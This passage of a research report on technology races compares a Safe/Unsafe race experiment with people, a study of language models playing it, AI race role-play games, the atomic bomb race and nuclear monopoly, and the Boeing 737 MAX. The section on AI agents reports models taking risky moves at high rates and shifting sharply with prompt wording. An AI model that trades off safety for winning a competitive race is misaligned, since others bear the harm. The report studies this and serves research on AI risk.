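| Player's own last move was Unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |

According to the main analysis, a player who has just played Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time chooses it about 65 percent of the time if the opponent has just played Unsafe. If both have just played Safe, being a step ahead lowers the rate from half to about 43 percent, and being a step behind raises it to about 57 percent. People who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe later, but this link was only marginally significant.

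The response to the opponent is the better supported of the two main findings. It appears in every version of the main analysis that tests for it, but is only half as large in the type of model that was preregistered. Some of the larger estimate may arise because certain pairs tend to play Unsafe in general.

The finding in the study's title is weaker. The effect of a player's position is barely statistically significant in one version of the main analysis and not significant in another that leaves out the player's opening move. The effect also depends on the player's previous move. After playing Unsafe against an opponent who played Safe, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. Together, the measured circumstances explain only a small part of people's choices.

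### What the experiment leaves out

Above all, a setback cost the winner some bonus money and hurt nobody else, whereas the argument about safety shortcuts relies heavily on harm to others. Losing also protected players from the risk. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a player facing an Unsafe opponent could do better by deliberately staying half a step behind than by winning. In a real race, coming second would not protect a company from a catastrophe.

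The amount of competition never varied either, since everyone had one rival and competed for the same prize. The experiment can therefore show how people's choices varied under the same level of competition, but not that competition makes them less careful. "Drives" in the title is too strong, because the researchers did not control who fell behind or what the opponent did, and both depended on earlier events in the race.

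The stakes were also low. The 100-point prize was worth £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2 for about 20 minutes. Someone who gambles with £2 may still be careful with a company. But executives often gamble with other people's money, which the volunteers could not do.

### AI agents in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, by a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han, reports how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played. In two-player races between copies of the same model, the share of Unsafe moves over the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For people, the share was 56 percent.

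Some models responded to the danger much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but did so 72 percent of the time when it was 60 percent and 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 switched almost completely from Unsafe at the lowest risk to Safe at the highest, the choices that leave both rigid players best off. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every risk level.

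A model can play Unsafe about as often as people do and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 54 percent of the time, but its moves depended little on what its opponent had just done. Pham and colleagues also sorted races into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

The models also responded strongly to instructions. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt about how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This differs from the test of people's attitudes to risk, which used their choice of gamble to measure a preference they already had, whereas the added sentence was an instruction about how to behave. If companies let agents make such decisions, the instructions they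 write could matter more than how close their rivals are.

Only two models, both from OpenAI, played in races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano made Unsafe moves 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate of Unsafe moves rose steadily with the number of companies. However, adding companies also changed the points for each move and lengthened the prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

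In these larger races, GPT-5-nano appeared to respond to falling behind by taking more risks. With no description of the executive, it played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With the boldest descriptions, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suggest the reversal is mechanical, because companies that play Unsafe more often are more likely to be in the lead. The same problem affects any study that compares leaders with laggards without randomly assigning who leads.

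Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, could follow the race it was in. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always gave the right points for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time, and the state after another move only 22 percent of the time. Its behaviour also depended on the story around the game, even when the rules were the same. It never played Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories.

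The test shows that a model can make sensible-looking moves without following the game. It does not show that the seven other models had the same weakness, and larger ones may well have tracked the race correctly. But nobody can tell from their moves alone, so their results are weaker evidence about strategy than they appear.

### Intelligence Rising

Teams in Intelligence Rising act out an AI race over four or five hours. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams usually represent governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. With more players, the organisers can add Google or another company. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that they had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, but "it just doesn't work". The creators also made an online version but find in-person games more instructive.

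*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Players tried to collect the resources that AI progress depends on, such as researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to chip supplies slowed progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable. American companies and political leaders often clashed over autonomous weapons, then reached agreements about policy or resources.

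Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Running the games also made the facilitators more worried about a race, especially one in which fears about AI lead to a war between states. Facilitators' recollections help identify recurring patterns, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often cooperation would hold. In a game that ends the same evening, teams lose little by breaking a promise and give up no real money or power by keeping one.

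The design of the game also shapes its outcome. Players take on the roles of rivals before they make any decisions, so a race is the natural starting point. The creators of any such game must decide what each technology can do and what can go wrong. If their rules make reckless development dangerous and let no single team stop it, good endings will require cooperation whoever is playing. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an earlier version after 30 events, lists education and promoting "shared visions for beneficial AI" among its aims. Those aims are reasonable for a workshop but differ from those of a neutral test.

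Role-play is more useful for finding moves that the mathematical models omit. Few race models include both companies and governments, so in most of them a company cannot trade help with weapons for chips or a favourable law. The facilitators saw players make bargains of this general kind. Such bargains might not make a real race safer, because a government that gives its companies more resources may also speed them up.

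### How the findings compare with the models

The human experiment gives some support to models in which rivals watch and respond to each other's moves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace because each expects the other to race if it does so first. The volunteers tended to respond to Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves, though it is unclear from the data whether they wanted to punish their rivals or feared losing. Responding this way can also lead rivals to keep acting recklessly after a single lapse. Unlike companies, the volunteers saw every move as soon as the round ended.

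The effect of position fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a state desperate not to lose gambles when it is behind. But the evidence for this effect is weak, and the volunteers had an obvious reason to gamble, because losing paid almost nothing. Companies that come second in a market can still earn a great deal. An experiment that gave the runner-up 40 of the 100 points could test whether a larger reward for second place makes people more careful, as Armstrong and colleagues' model implies.

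People were indifferent to whether the risk was 60 or 90 percent, much as the harm from a catastrophe does not deter a player in the RAND model whose rival is already accelerating. The reason must be different, though, because a volunteer could avoid the risk entirely by playing Safe. Some may have found the prize worth the gamble, and others may have paid little attention to the number. This is a reason for caution about models such as Gan's, in which labs weigh small changes in risk exactly, although a company has more time and more reason to make such calculations than someone playing for £2.

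Two disputed points remain untested with people. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they don't know how capable anyone is, but every volunteer could see who was ahead. Hiding the players' progress would be easy. Models also give different answers on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, and each volunteer faced only one competitor.

The experiment provides even less evidence about a lasting monopoly. The rules gave the winner the whole prize, and a five-step lead earned no more than a half-step lead. Being ahead did not speed up a player's next move, and the race ended before the winner could use its position against the loser.

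## The race for the atomic bomb and the American nuclear monopoly

Unlike the experiments, the race for the atomic bomb had enormous stakes and continued to matter after someone had won. From 1939, scientists in Britain and the United States tried to build the bomb before Germany could, and from 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country that had it. This history shows how careful people were when they believed a terrible rival was close, and what the winner then did with its lead.

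### A race against a rival that had dropped out

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that gives a nuclear bomb its energy. By the following spring the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, warned the government in 1940 that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply would be to threaten to use one in return.

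The American effort to build the bomb started slowly, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). A badly run committee spent about $15 million in three years. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, and the government spent $1.8 billion over the next three years. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

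By July 1940 German scientists knew that plutonium, an element that forms inside a reactor, could fuel a bomb, and in April 1942 they passed one milestone in reactor design three months before the Americans did. But Germany gave up its bomb programme that year, and its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies did not know this, and the Americans kept racing against Germany for about two more years. The Allies did very little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Ord finds this puzzling, because they had repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied the programme.

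Ord nevertheless thinks that it was reasonable to race. Germany had started early and had enough industry to build a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Its main weaknesses were the loss of scientists it had driven into exile and a faulty measurement that led it to reject graphite for reactors. This is a good defence of starting the race, but a weaker one of continuing it for so long without checking on Germany's progress.

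Ignorance of Germany's progress also led the Americans towards a second weapon. In late 1942 they began to fear that Germany had a working reactor and could poison Allied food with radioactive material. By mid-1943 some of the leading scientists were studying how to do the same to Germany, until further analysis showed that a German attack of this kind was unlikely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is safest when rivals know nothing about each other, and Ord offers this episode as a case where ignorance increased the danger. But he thinks that if Germany had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got, it would very likely have expanded its programme.

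### Why the work went on without Germany

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from the physicist Joseph Rotblat's memoir of the project, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined to deter Hitler. He already doubted that Germany could win the race, but *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project long before, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. *Retrospective*, an obituary by John Holdren, says he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

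Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. By Rotblat's account, these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work. He wrote some 40 years later and doesn't vouch for Groves's exact words, but his list of motives is believable because none of them depends on Germany.

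The project also made it hard for doubts to spread. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, insisted that Rotblat tell no one why he was leaving, so Rotblat and his superior agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had earlier told the scientists not to discuss policy.

The money already spent was another reason to continue. Just over half of all the spending came in 1944, and about two thirds of the total went to construction. By the time the news about Germany arrived, most of the plants had been built, and finishing the bomb cost much less than starting it had. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, the future secretary of state James Byrnes argued that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

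In most models of the race, a developer whose rivals drop out has less reason to hurry. The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany was out of the race, partly because of momentum and partly because the war with Japan was another reason to hurry. A company that began racing out of fear of a competitor could also find new reasons to continue after that competitor had gone.

### Whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere

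In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead Los Alamos, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

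Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked on the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he told John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The fullest surviving calculation is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote for Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1946, a year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works:

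1. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which heats the surrounding air.
2. The hot electrons in the air give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these, so their energy escapes.
3. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

Konopinski and colleagues defined the safety factor as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. If air loses three units of energy for every unit that fusion adds, the factor is 3 and the reaction dies out. Ignition requires a factor below 1. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for example that nuclei fuse about as often as their size allows. Even then, losses always exceeded gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could reach them. According to the report, as quoted in Inside Science's *The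 Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, collisions between electrons and light would provide a further safeguard by draining away additional energy, even with a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

Konopinski and colleagues were less confident at the end of the report, where they called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment. Compton and Oppenheimer had also concluded in 1942 that experiments were necessary, but nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured this in the early 1950s, with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that fusion was less likely than assumed in the report.

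The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had set a limit of about three in a million on the odds of catastrophe, and that the calculated odds were slightly lower. Accounts of the interview differ on the number. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of ignition.

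Ord credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but doubts that they managed it well. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and they badly wanted to find that the test was safe. He would have asked a separate team to repeat the analysis and a "red team" to argue against the test. He also points to the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which exploded with three times the expected force because Los Alamos had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The comparison is a little unfair, because the lithium assumption made the bomb look weaker than it was, whereas the assumptions about nitrogen exaggerated the danger. But Ord's two precautions would have added almost nothing to the cost of a project that size.

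There are some signs that the first test was rushed, though Germany had already surrendered and the deadline came from diplomacy. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and if the test had been postponed, he would have entered the talks without knowing whether the bomb worked. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the organisers gave up some security to improve safety and get the news to Truman. However, they neither warned nor evacuated the people living nearby, and fallout reached them. Scientists had thoroughly examined the danger that would have killed them too, but they took less care over fallout, which mainly threatened strangers. This broadly fits the argument about externalities.

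### The missile gap

Americans later overestimated the Soviet Union, as they had Germany. In the late 1950s, many believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. These missiles can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The table compares American estimates with the number of missiles actually in place.

| Source of the figure | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBMs |
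|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate, August 1958 | 1960 | 100 |
| The same estimate | 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| Air Force intelligence chief | Mid-1960 | 50 |
| Intelligence estimate for 1959 | Mid-1960 | 35 |
| The same estimate | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| Intelligence estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual deployment | Mid-1960 | 4 |

The forecast for mid-1961 comes from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, and the sharp reduction comes from the department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*. The count of four comes from the military history site Weapons and Warfare, which also reports that the Soviet Union never deployed more missiles of that type.

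The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build, not what the government had decided to build. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that people then compared such forecasts with the missiles the United States planned to have. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), a draft paper from the agency's files, also blames the impression made by Soviet missile tests and space flights from the summer of 1957. In April 1960 a group of American intelligence officers reported that they knew of only one operational launch site, but the official estimate did not collapse until 1961, when better information arrived.

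In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl draw on this history to argue that fears of a rival's progress can be overblown and costly. They borrow the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that is poorly matched to the threats a state faces. As with the Manhattan Project, the United States continued its effort after learning the truth about its rival's progress, and it deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

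Belfield and Ruhl say the supposed AI race between the United States and China is one of the claims that need checking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI, although China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The warning to check whether a rival is really racing applies less directly to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic can buy access to each other's products, so each knows that its rival is real. But each could still be wrong about the other's unreleased models, or about whether the other would slow down if it did.

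### Four years with the only bomb

The American monopoly began with very few weapons. These are the numbers at the end of each year, from figures that the American government later declassified:

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly while it lasted, but Truman did not act on their proposals. In early 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the nuclear plants of any country outside its alliances that began to make atomic weapons. Around the same time, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy, which he saw as a step towards world government.

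The US government proposed international control without the threat. In 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, recommended an Atomic Development Authority to control all the material that could fuel a bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement it never took effect.

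The United States and the Soviet Union argued about whether inspection or disarmament should come first because each order left one of them exposed. If the Soviet Union had opened its mines and laboratories first and the deal had then collapsed, the United States would still have had bombs and the Soviet Union would have lost time. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have given up its advantage for a promise it could not verify. A country that is behind can see even a sincere offer of international control from the leader as a way to make the lead permanent.

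It is also unclear how sincere the offer was. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) includes a summary of a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe of the years 1944 to 1951. They find that radical schemes for control can attract broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support "can be tenuous and cynical". The conduct of both governments fits that description. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the negotiations, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb.

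Earlier, in 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr had urged the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to make the Soviets partners in controlling it. Ord reports that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt but Winston Churchill immediately rejected the idea. In hindsight, the Allies had little to lose, because Soviet spies were already collecting secrets about the bomb.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

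In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists. That March, Soviet spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb, which changed the programme's direction. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet count, the stolen material came to 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord cites common estimates that it saved the programme one to two years.

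The Americans themselves gave the Soviet Union some help. Hiroshima proved that the bomb could work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once. Six days after the bombing, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account meant to establish what scientists could and could not discuss. Its first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, a process that can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised that the process must be important.

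The United States and Britain also tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium. By the end of the war they controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. But uranium is common in lower-grade ores, and stocks that Soviet troops seized in Germany let the Soviet Union start its first plutonium reactor about a year earlier than it otherwise could have. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a month after the CIA had still put the most likely date at mid-1953.

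Later American leads were shorter, as Ord's dates show.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953, or 1955 by a stricter definition | 1–3 |
| ICBM | 1959 | 1960 | 1 |

The LessWrong post *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later, but probably in several countries at about the same time. If so, the race produced the American monopoly. The claim is hard to test because the Soviet Union learned so much from the American project that its own bomb would also have taken longer without it.

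### Why the lead did not become permanent

The small stockpile is a good explanation for the first three years. Ord puts the immediate death toll at Hiroshima at 70,000, compared with 100,000 in a single conventional raid on Tokyo. Conventional bombing had killed about half a million Soviet civilians during the war, and the Soviet Union had fought on. Nine or 13 more bombs would probably not have forced it to surrender, and its army could have responded by invading western Europe. Even in May 1949, a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the country surrender.

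Espionage shortened the monopoly but does not explain why the United States didn't exploit it. Without the spies, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951. The delay might have mattered, because the monopoly was becoming formidable as the American stockpile grew, to about 300 weapons at the end of 1950 and more than 400 a year later.

Yet the United States did not attack in those years, although the Soviet Union had only a few bombs and the American advantage was still overwhelming. In 1950 NSC 68, a strategy paper for Truman, rejected preventive war because an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet leadership surrender and because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Unwillingness seems to explain more of the American restraint as the stockpile grows, but nobody can fully separate it from the military doubts. A government with a sure way to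 win with few losses might have had fewer scruples, and a different government might have had none. The four-year American monopoly therefore fell short of a decisive strategic advantage partly because of which government held it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Manhattan Project was a government program with no customers or shareholders, and the president alone could have stopped it. An AI company must keep raising money, which gives it more reason to hurry, but its government can regulate or seize it. No higher authority had that power over the United States in 1945. The nuclear case is therefore a better guide to a race between countries than to one between companies, and it offers little evidence of what a company would do with a monopoly that its own government could break.

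Nuclear weapons brought in no revenue, so the United States could exploit its monopoly only by threatening or committing mass killing, and its unwillingness to do that protected everyone else. An AI company could exploit its lead by selling a product that people want. It could become dominant without being ruthless, so American restraint in the 1940s is poor evidence that an AI leader would hold back. Better AI may also help to build still better AI, whereas owning bombs did not make the next bomb much easier to design.

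A state that won the AI race would face an obstacle that the United States did not face in 1945, though, because its rivals already have nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every missile. If he is right, even a huge lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power. His argument does not apply to a company that takes over a market.

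Nuclear progress was also easier to see than AI progress. The United States detected the Soviet test within days from radioactive particles in the air. CEPA, a research institute, observes that in earlier arms races people could tell who led by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. Such counts can be badly wrong, as the missile gap showed. AI improves in many small steps, and no single event comparable to a nuclear test would show that someone has built advanced AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, point out that nuclear work needs distinctive facilities, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets, so compliance with a Baruch Plan for AI would be harder to verify than compliance with the original.

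AI is also much easier to copy than the bomb was. The 10,000 pages of secrets the Soviet Union obtained saved it much of the scientific work, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Scientific work had made up only about 8 percent of the cost of the American project. But a stolen or downloaded AI model is a finished product. Ord expects that even an AI project with security as tight as that of Los Alamos would lose key ideas within two months to two years, too soon for a leader to count on doing its safety work at the end. However, while a bomb design remained useful for decades, a copied model may be out of date within months, so a follower that relies on copying has to keep doing it.

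## Races and monopolies in other industries

Unlike the Manhattan Project, aircraft makers and technology companies have customers, shareholders and regulators to satisfy, as AI companies increasingly do. Their history is therefore more useful for judging how commercial competition affects safety and how long a leader can stay ahead.

### How competition with Airbus shaped the Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with new engines expected to burn up to 15 percent less fuel. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran the airliner business at Airbus's American rival Boeing, told employees that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on its competing 737 and that a completely new aircraft was probably the better answer. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly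 warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus.

Boeing then dropped the new design and decided to re-engine the 737 after all. One analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. In July American ordered 260 Airbus jets and committed to 100 of the re-engined 737s, which became the 737 MAX. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

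The new engines were too large to fit in the old position under the 737's low wings, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

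Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million for Southwest Airlines if the regulator required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Avoiding the simulator became a design objective, and it influenced several decisions about the software and the cockpit:

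- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not add training, and the committee found no evidence that it told the regulator.
- In June 2013 staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact".
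- The same year, managers rejected an extra, computer-based check on airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.
- In March 2016 managers gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and Boeing did not analyse again what would happen if the system failed.

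On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that pressure over costs, schedule and production had undermined safety. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from testing the aircraft's electronics. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, warned its general manager that rushing was harming quality. Pierson later testified that when he said the military would have stopped production, the manager replied that the military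 was not a profit-making organisation. The evidence about training is more revealing than the evidence about the factory, because it links a commercial promise to the design and concealment of the software involved in both crashes.

Competition with Airbus clearly explains why Boeing modified an old aircraft and hurried to sell it, but it explains the failures of design and oversight less completely. Current and former employees told the committee that financial goals had begun to displace engineering after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, long before the A320neo. Investigators had also found similar failures in another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after battery fires in 2013. Boeing was not short of money either, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

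The crashes had also cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest under the training clause. The usual externality argument, that a company cuts safety because others bear the harm, therefore explains only part of what happened. Michael Teal, the project's chief engineer, told investigators that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had struggled with it. In most models of the AI race, a developer knows what risk it is taking, but at Boeing, pressure seems to have kept some of that knowledge from the people who made the decision.

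### What the Apollo 1 inquiry said about the schedule

On 27 January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal. The United States was trying to land people on the moon by the end of the decade and before the Soviet Union, so pressure to meet the deadline was an obvious possible cause. The writer Eric Bergaust later accused NASA, the American space agency, of putting speed above safety.

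The official review board did not reach that conclusion. According to *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, the board thought that "some minor malfunction" had most probably started the fire, which could spread because the cabin contained pressurized pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material. Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. The board blamed the Apollo team for neglecting ordinary questions of crew safety while working on the harder problems of space travel. It also found that a long revision of the test procedure had arrived only the evening before, too late for staff to learn it properly, but judged that this had not contributed to the fire.

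The board's silence on the deadline doesn't rule it out as a cause. NASA was investigating itself, and critics said at the time that it could not be impartial. *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft, defends the agency, arguing that "meeting schedules was not the whole story" and quoting Grissom, a few weeks before the fire, accepting that the work was risky. But an astronaut who accepts the risks of spaceflight has not necessarily accepted a hurried ground test.

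Habit explains the use of pure oxygen at least as well as haste does. NASA had used it in the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fatal fire, and engineers who weren't in a hurry could also have come to trust it. The schedule also seems to have had room for more care, since NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft and still reached the moon in July 1969, ahead of the Soviet Union. The board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* treated reliability as a requirement for both safety and mission success, whereas in the simplest race models every precaution slows a team down.

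### Why aviation was careful with AI

In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt studied how the aviation industry had adopted AI and found little sign of a race to the bottom, even though airlines and manufacturers compete hard. Gupta (2020), summarizing the paper, writes that the industry has moved carefully, starting with uses where a mistake would not endanger a flight. It has strong reasons to be cautious, since a manufacturer can't sell an aircraft until a regulator certifies it, a crash brings lawsuits, and passengers and airlines may avoid a model they no longer trust.

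All three also applied to the 737 MAX, in the same industry and at about the same time. The main difference is how regulators treated the new technology. A neural network that helps to fly an aircraft is obviously new and hard to certify, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. A company that wanted to rush one into service would have had to persuade the regulator first. MCAS was conventional software in the twelfth revision of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing could present it as a small change, and had a reason to, because the rules for new functions were strict.

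Oversight of the MAX was also weaker than the rules suggest. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf, and one of them agreed to the plan to play down MCAS. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they felt undue pressure. Boeing could face legal liability and damage to its reputation only after people had died.

Boeing also faced more commercial pressure. In 2011 it risked losing one of its most loyal customers within months, while no airline was threatening to switch suppliers over AI in the cockpit. Hunt's study therefore shows that companies in a competitive industry can be patient with a new technology, but not that they would stay patient if they began losing large orders to a rival that used it. AI companies already compete for customers on what their models can do, so their position is closer to Boeing's.

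### Do first movers win?

Developers have less reason to rush if the first company into a market usually loses its lead. Until the early 1990s, most research suggested that these pioneers tended to keep it. In surveys of businesses, pioneers had an average market share of around 30 percent, and almost half led their markets. But failed companies don't answer surveys, and successful ones may misremember who came first. In one widely used database, 52 percent of businesses described themselves as pioneers.

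In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis avoided these problems by working from historical records. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using 450 articles and 125 books, many of them written when the products were new. They defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling there under its original brand name. In 36 categories, they could identify the pioneer and measure its performance. They compared pioneers with early leaders, the firms with the largest market share when a category began to grow quickly.

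| | Failed | Average market share | Still leading the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers, all 36 categories | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Pioneers, 16 categories that began after the Second World War | 44% | 7% | 6% |
| Early leaders, all 36 categories | 8% | 28% | 53% |
| Early leaders, the 16 post-war categories | 6% | 20% | 44% |

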